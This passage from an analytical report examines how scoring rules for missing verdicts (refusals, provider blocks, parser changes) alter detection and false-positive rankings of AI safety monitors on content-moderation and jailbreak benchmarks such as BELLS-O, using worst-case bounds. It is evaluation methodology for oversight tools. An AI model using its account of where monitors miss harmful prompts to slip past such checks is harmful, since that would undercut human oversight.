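Strict and loose modes had almost the same average scores in the Qwen Team's results, but here their averages differ by more than four points. One reason is that the two permissive benchmarks make up two-fifths of this set but only two-sevenths of the Qwen Team's. Even the average for a single mode therefore depends on how many permissive benchmarks the evaluators include, so they should also publish the score for each benchmark.

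If the table of outcomes keeps the middle label as a third row, readers can work out the rates for either mode and see how many cases would go to reviewers if the company escalated the hedges. Readers usually can't recover these counts from F1 scores. They can for SimpleSafetyTests, because all 100 of its prompts are harmful. The 8B model's scores of 99.5 and 97.4 there mean that it labelled 95 prompts "unsafe", four "controversial" and one "safe".

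Evaluators who need a single figure can choose the mode or threshold on separate data. Ding and colleagues built a benchmark with three levels of strictness and set aside 400 cases for choosing thresholds. They also set a threshold at each level for competing open-source guardrails, which is fairer than comparing an adjustable monitor with fixed ones. Replacing FlexGuard's default thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 with ones chosen on the 400 cases raised its average F1 from 80.3 to 81.8 on prompts and from 78.7 to 80.3 on responses.

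Choosing the threshold by F1 alone seems to have made both Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard flag everything. At the strict level, half of the cases in this benchmark are harmful, so a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 66.67%. Llama Guard 3 has exactly this score on both prompts and responses. WildGuard has it on responses, and at the moderate level, where 37.5% of cases are harmful, it scores 54.55%, which is also the F1 for flagging everything. A limit on the false-positive rate would have prevented this.

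## How the scoring rule changes which monitor looks best

Whether Qwen3Guard beat PolyGuard on prompts depended on how Qwen3Guard's middle label was scored. The scoring of missing verdicts can also change how monitors rank. *BELLS-O* provides the best evidence of the size of this effect, because Waibl and colleagues scored some of their monitors' replies under more than one rule and published enough counts for readers to try other rules.

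### The same replies under different rules

Provider blocks affect false positives most, because *BELLS-O* counts them as "harmful". When Waibl and colleagues excluded the blocks instead, the false-positive rate on jailbreak datasets fell from 14.4% to 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 25.6% to 14.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This change moved Sonnet 4.6 from the eighth-lowest rate among the 19 monitors to the lowest.

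Excluding blocks also lowers detection, because most blocked prompts were harmful. Based on the published counts, Sonnet 4.6's detection rate, pooled over all six jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets, would fall from about 79% to 73%, and Sonnet 4.5's from about 77% to 70%. The original figures are more useful to a company that calls these models through Anthropic's interface, because it gets the filter along with the model. The 3.5% describes only Sonnet 4.6's own verdicts on the prompts the filter let through.

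Written refusals matter most for the comparison between gpt-oss-20b, which often refused, and the larger gpt-oss-120b, which answered nearly every jailbreak prompt. The larger model's lead in detection depends on how the scoring rule counts those refusals.

| Treatment of missing verdicts | Lead of gpt-oss-120b in jailbreak detection |
|---|---|
| Each model scored on the prompts it answered | 20.9 points |
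| Both models scored on the prompts that both answered | 18.5 points |
| Written refusals count as "harmful" | 11.1 points |
| All missing verdicts count as alarms | 10.1 points |
| All missing verdicts count as misses | 41.8 points |

Waibl and colleagues reported the second and third figures, and the others follow from their published rates and counts. The larger model leads every time, but a 42-point lead could justify a much higher price than a 10-point lead.

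The false-positive comparison depends more on the scoring rule. On benign prompts that both models answered, gpt-oss-120b's false-positive rate was 3.6 points higher than the other model's. Counting refusals as "harmful" reduced the difference to 0.4 points, which is well within chance. This affects the benchmark finding by Waibl and colleagues that the newer or larger model flagged fewer benign prompts in five of six pairs from the same developer. This pair was the exception, and counting refusals as "harmful" nearly eliminates it.

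Comparing two separate runs is a less reliable way to measure the effect of a scoring rule. Waibl and colleagues compared their content-moderation results with a run from about six months earlier and found that gpt-oss-20b's detection rate on request-response pairs had risen by 7.0 points. They attribute the rise to excluding written refusals, which the earlier run had scored as misses. This explanation fits the size of the rise, because counting the model's missing verdicts as misses would lower its current rate of 78.8% by about 7 points.

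On user requests, however, the same model had three times as many missing verdicts. The same rule change should have raised its detection rate by about 13 points, but the rate fell by 0.3 points. Perhaps the earlier run handled refusals differently on that dataset, or another change cancelled the effect. Scoring the same stored replies under both rules avoids this uncertainty.

The parser, the code that maps replies to labels, can matter as much as the scoring rule. ThinkGuard, a specialized guardrail, gained 9.0 points of detection on requests and 9.5 on request-response pairs between the two runs, mainly because the researchers changed the parser. With its earlier score on the pairs, ThinkGuard would rank 20th of 23 monitors instead of 15th. The 7-point rise for gpt-oss-20b did not change its rank, because no other monitor scored between its old and new rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about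 4 points from changes to the mapping, and NVIDIA's Nemotron guardrail lost 3.2 on the pairs.

ThinkGuard has no missing verdicts in the current results, so its coverage alone doesn't show that its score depended heavily on the parser.

### From a single rate to a range

Evaluators can also report the full range of rates that the missing verdicts allow. In the notation of the earlier table, this range runs from the "pass" rate, a / (a + b + c), to the "alarm" rate, (a + b) / (a + b + c). If one monitor's lowest possible rate is above another's highest, the first monitor does better on this test whatever the missing verdicts would have been. If the ranges overlap, the ranking depends on what evaluators assume about the missing verdicts.

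Economists call such a range a worst-case bound. When data are missing, Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting from these bounds and then examining what stronger assumptions would add. The usual alternative is to assume data are missing at random, which gives a single figure. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible unless an experiment has made it true by design. Nobody assigns a monitor's refusals at random, so his objection applies to them.

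Manski also separates statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from uncertainty due to missing data, which does not, because a larger sample also contains more missing cases. The confidence intervals in *BELLS-O* cover only statistical imprecision. For gpt-oss-20b on user requests, the published 95% interval runs from 58.5% to 65.1%. Testing the model on ten times as many requests would narrow that interval but would not reduce the uncertainty from the fifth of requests it leaves without a verdict.

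The main objection to the bounds is that they are often too wide to be useful. Manski recounts that William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a similar worst-case approach for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting values too large. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes the same complaint about worst-case bounds on a treatment's effect, which often include zero and so can't show whether the treatment helps or harms. Each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, so half of the relevant outcomes are never observed.

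Evaluators of monitors have an easier problem, because they can run every monitor on every case. The range is only as wide as the share of missing verdicts, which is less than one percentage point for most monitors in *BELLS-O*. That share can be much larger in other settings. *AfriGuard* (2026), a study of AI safety in African languages, tested language models as judges on 50 prompts per language, and up to 70% of the judgements on unsafe prompts failed or were blocked. If a judge with 70% of its verdicts missing were right on 90% of the cases it answered, its accuracy on all cases could be anything from 27% to 97%. That range is too wide to be useful for choosing a judge, but it gives a fairer picture of the judge's accuracy than the 90% does.

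### A fifth of the requests without a verdict

On content moderation, gpt-oss-20b has the widest range, which occurs on user requests. Its detection rate there averages 61.9% over five runs and ranks 22nd of 24 monitors. In an average run it gave no verdict on 276 of the 1,400 requests, but the published table doesn't show how many of those were harmful.

If all 276 missing verdicts were on harmful requests, the model answered 824 of the 1,100 harmful requests and flagged 510 of those 824 (61.9%). Its detection rate is then 510 / 1,100, or about 46%, if missing verdicts count as misses, and 786 / 1,100, or about 71%, if they count as alarms.

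The assumption seems close to the truth, because the published confidence interval for the model's false-positive rate would be wider if the model had left more than about 13 of the 300 benign requests unanswered. If 13 of the missing verdicts were on benign requests, the range would be 47% to 71%, nearly the same as under the assumption.

| Monitor | Detection rate on user requests |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 74.1% |
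| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% |
| *gpt-oss-20b, missing verdicts as alarms* | *71%* |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% |
| *gpt-oss-20b, missing verdicts excluded* | *61.9%* |
| Azure's analyze-text | 52.9% |
| *gpt-oss-20b, missing verdicts as misses* | *46%* |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% |

Counting gpt-oss-20b's missing verdicts as alarms moves it above Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama Guard 4, while counting them as misses moves it below Azure's analyze-text, whose score comes from a single run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stays ahead of gpt-oss-20b either way, but its lead could be very small. Sonnet gave no verdict on about 30 requests. If those were all harmful and counted as misses, its detection rate would be 72.0%, and its lead over gpt-oss-20b's highest rate would be smaller than the sampling error on either rate.

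A company that has already chosen its fail mode needs only the end of the range that applies to it. The full range is for readers who want to know how well the model recognizes harm, or who don't know how the buyer's system will behave.

Those readers can narrow the range with an assumption weaker than randomness, that gpt-oss-20b would have flagged the unanswered requests at least as often as the answered ones. Its lowest possible rate would then be 61.9% instead of 46%, which keeps it above analyze-text but doesn't settle whether it ranks above or below Haiku and Llama Guard. There is some evidence for this assumption from the jailbreak tests, discussed below, but none from the user requests themselves.

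### Ranges on the jailbreak tests

For the jailbreak datasets, Waibl and colleagues report how many harmful and benign prompts each monitor answered, so we can calculate the ranges without assuming how the missing verdicts were split between the two. The rates in the table below are averages over the four datasets, as on the leaderboard, and provider blocks still count as "harmful".

| Monitor | Lowest | Published | Highest |
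|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 88.0% | 89.1% | 89.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.0% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0% | 77.7% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.2% | 67.3% | 78.1% |

The top two monitors are clearly ahead of the bottom three, though the order within each group is uncertain. GPT-5-nano ranks third on the jailbreak leaderboard and gpt-oss-120b fourth, but they tie at 88.0% if missing verdicts count as misses for both. GPT-5-nano gave no verdict on about 2% of harmful prompts, which is enough to erase its lead of less than a percentage point. That lead wasn't statistically significant anyway, so the results don't support ranking one above the other.

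The position of gpt-oss-20b is the least certain. If the other monitors keep their published rates, it could rank anywhere from 9th to 18th of 19.

The same calculation works for false positives. The rate for gpt-oss-20b on benign jailbreak prompts could be anywhere from 7.8% to 20.3%, depending on the scoring rule, while the rate for gpt-oss-120b is about 15% under any scoring rule. So the published data show which of the two detects more jailbreaks, but not which raises fewer false alarms.

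### How many missing verdicts it takes to change the order

Suppose monitor A leads monitor B. Let R be a monitor's detection rate on the harmful cases it answered, and u the share of harmful cases on which it gave no verdict. A's lowest possible rate is R_A × (1 − u_A), and B's highest is R_B × (1 − u_B) + u_B. A is certain to stay ahead if the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to

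R_A − R_B > u_A × R_A + u_B × (1 − R_B)

The left side is the published gap. On the right, the first term is the most that A could lose from its missing verdicts, and the second is the most that B could gain. Neither term can exceed the share of missing verdicts it contains. If the gap is larger than the two shares combined, which a reader can often check in a few seconds, no way of scoring the missing verdicts can reverse the ranking.

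If only one monitor has missing verdicts, the condition gives a threshold for its missing share. If the trailing monitor has the missing verdicts, the order can change once u_B exceeds (R_A − R_B) / (1 − R_B). If the leader has them, the threshold is (R_A − R_B) / R_A. The thresholds for gpt-oss-20b and four monitors that answered every user request are as follows.

| Published order | Gap | Missing share needed to change it | Share missing from gpt-oss-20b |
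|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 above gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 points | 7.1% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 4 above gpt-oss-20b | 8.5 points | 22.3% | 25% |
| omni-moderation above gpt-oss-20b | 12.2 points | 32.0% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b above analyze-text | 9.0 points | 14.5% | 25% |

This condition is strict because it covers the case where A's missing verdicts count as misses and B's count as alarms. A company that applies one rule to both monitors can use a less strict condition. If missing verdicts count as misses for both, A falls behind B when (1 − u_A) × R_A is less than (1 − u_B) × R_B. If they count as alarms for both, the better monitor is the one that explicitly passed the smaller share of harmful cases, (1 − u) × (1 − R).

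When monitors have high detection rates, it takes far fewer missing verdicts to change their ranking under the "pass" rule than under the "alarm" rule. On user requests, Qwen3Guard 8B in strict mode detected 94.9% of harmful requests and gpt-oss-120b detected 93.5%, and both answered everything. If Qwen3Guard had left just 17 of the 1,100 harmful requests unanswered, with the same detection rate on the rest, it would have lost its lead under the "pass" rule. For gpt-oss-120b to catch up under the "alarm" rule, it would have needed to leave about 237 unanswered. Counting a missing verdict as an alarm raises a monitor's score only slightly because the monitor would probably have flagged the case anyway, whereas counting it as a miss lowers its score by nearly a full detection.

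Most false-positive rates are close to zero, so counting even a few missing verdicts as alarms can change a monitor's ranking. Qwen3Guard 8B flagged none of the 300 benign requests. Three missing verdicts, if counted as alarms, would have raised its rate to 1%, worse than 18 of the other 23 monitors.

### Where the rule hardly matters

On the content-moderation leaderboards, the 11 monitors with the highest detection rates on user requests gave a verdict on every request, and the top 13 on request-response pairs gave one on every pair. The order within these groups is therefore the same whether the scoring rule excludes missing verdicts, counts them as misses or counts them as alarms.

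Some of those verdicts are provider blocks, but excluding them would lower GPT-5.2's detection rate on the pairs only from 95.4% to about 95.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's on user requests only from 92.1% to about 91.7%. The changes are small because both models flag nearly everything harmful that their providers' filters let through. If the blocks were counted as misses, GPT-5.2 would drop to about 92% on the pairs and lose its place among the leaders there. A block could become a miss in practice if a company's software treated the blocked call to the monitor as a technical error and let the message through.

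Excluding Anthropic's blocks also has little effect on the comparison between types of monitor. On benign jailbreak prompts, the median false-positive rate is 14.2% for general-purpose models and 50.4% for specialized detectors. Excluding the blocks lowers the first figure to about 13.3% and does not change the second. The drop is small because the exclusion affects only the two Sonnet models, and the median is taken over 14 models. Waibl and colleagues report that the exclusion changed none of their conclusions about the two types.

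The scoring rule therefore matters most to a company choosing between specific general-purpose models, especially if one of them refuses often or is behind a provider's filter.

### Comparing monitors on the cases both answered

Evaluators can avoid choosing a rule by dropping every case that either monitor left unanswered and comparing the two on the rest. Both are then scored on the same cases, and evaluators don't have to assign any labels. However, one monitor's refusals affect which cases the other is tested on.

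Suppose there are 1,000 harmful cases, 800 easy and 200 hard. Monitor A gives a verdict on every case and flags 90% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Monitor B flags 92% of the easy ones and gives no verdict on the hard ones.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on the 800 shared cases | 90% | 92% |
| Harmful cases flagged, out of 1,000 | 860 | 736 |

B wins on the shared cases because its refusals removed the 200 cases where A was useful. Excluding missing verdicts separately for each monitor would also favour B, by 92% to 86%. Scoring both monitors on the same cases removes the difference in difficulty, but it doesn't make those cases representative.

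With three or more monitors, the results can be circular. Suppose each of three monitors leaves a different third of the cases unanswered. Any two monitors then have only one third of the cases that both answered, and that third is different for each pair. The first monitor can beat the second on their shared cases, the second can beat the third, and the third can beat the first, so no ranking fits all three results.

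The two gpt-oss models are a real example of how shared cases can differ from the rest. The larger model's lead in jailbreak detection is 20.9 points on the leaderboard but only 18.5 on the prompts that both answered. Since the larger model answered almost everything, the drop comes mainly from removing the prompts that the smaller model skipped. The larger model must have done better on those prompts. A rough calculation puts its detection rate at about 93% on the skipped prompts and 86% on the shared ones.

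So the skipped prompts seem to have been easier than average, at least for a model from the same developer. This supports the assumption that gpt-oss-20b would have flagged at least its usual share of them. It also suggests that the model's published detection rate understates its ability to recognize harm, though the rate does not understate how many harmful prompts a fail-open system would let through.

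Comparing models on shared cases works better when few results are missing and the reasons they are missing have little to do with the model. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, scores a run as zero if the model submits nothing, gives a malformed answer or runs out of budget. It drops a run only if something outside the model failed, such as the provider's interface. Its comparisons between pairs of models still cover 156 to 160 tasks each, so dropped runs can hardly change the order unless two models are very close. Long tasks might fail more often because they make more calls to the interface, but so few tasks are missing that this would have little effect.

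A more ambitious approach is to estimate what each monitor would have scored if it had answered everything. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, call this the counterfactual score. In their example, a customer is choosing between two image-recognition services. Each has a free version that sometimes abstains and a paid version that never does. The customer wants to know which paid version is better but can see only the free versions' answers.

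Their method estimates the missing scores from answered cases with similar content, so it can account for a monitor that abstains more often on some kinds of case than on others. It requires the test cases to be independent of the classifier's training data, so that the decision to abstain can depend on the right answer only through the content of the case. It also requires every case to have some chance of getting an answer. Choe and colleagues point out that if a classifier always abstains on a certain kind of input, it could be arbitrarily bad at that kind without anyone being able to tell.

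The second requirement is the harder one for monitors to meet. In the repeated runs of gpt-oss-20b, some requests got a verdict in one run and not in another, but others may never get one, however often evaluators repeat them. Choe and colleagues suggest that a policy may have to guarantee occasional answers in safety-critical uses. If abstention is a setting in the vendor's software, the vendor could meet such a policy by switching it off for a small random share of cases. If refusals come from the model's training, the vendor has no such setting to change, and evaluators have only the worst-case range for requests that the model always refuses.
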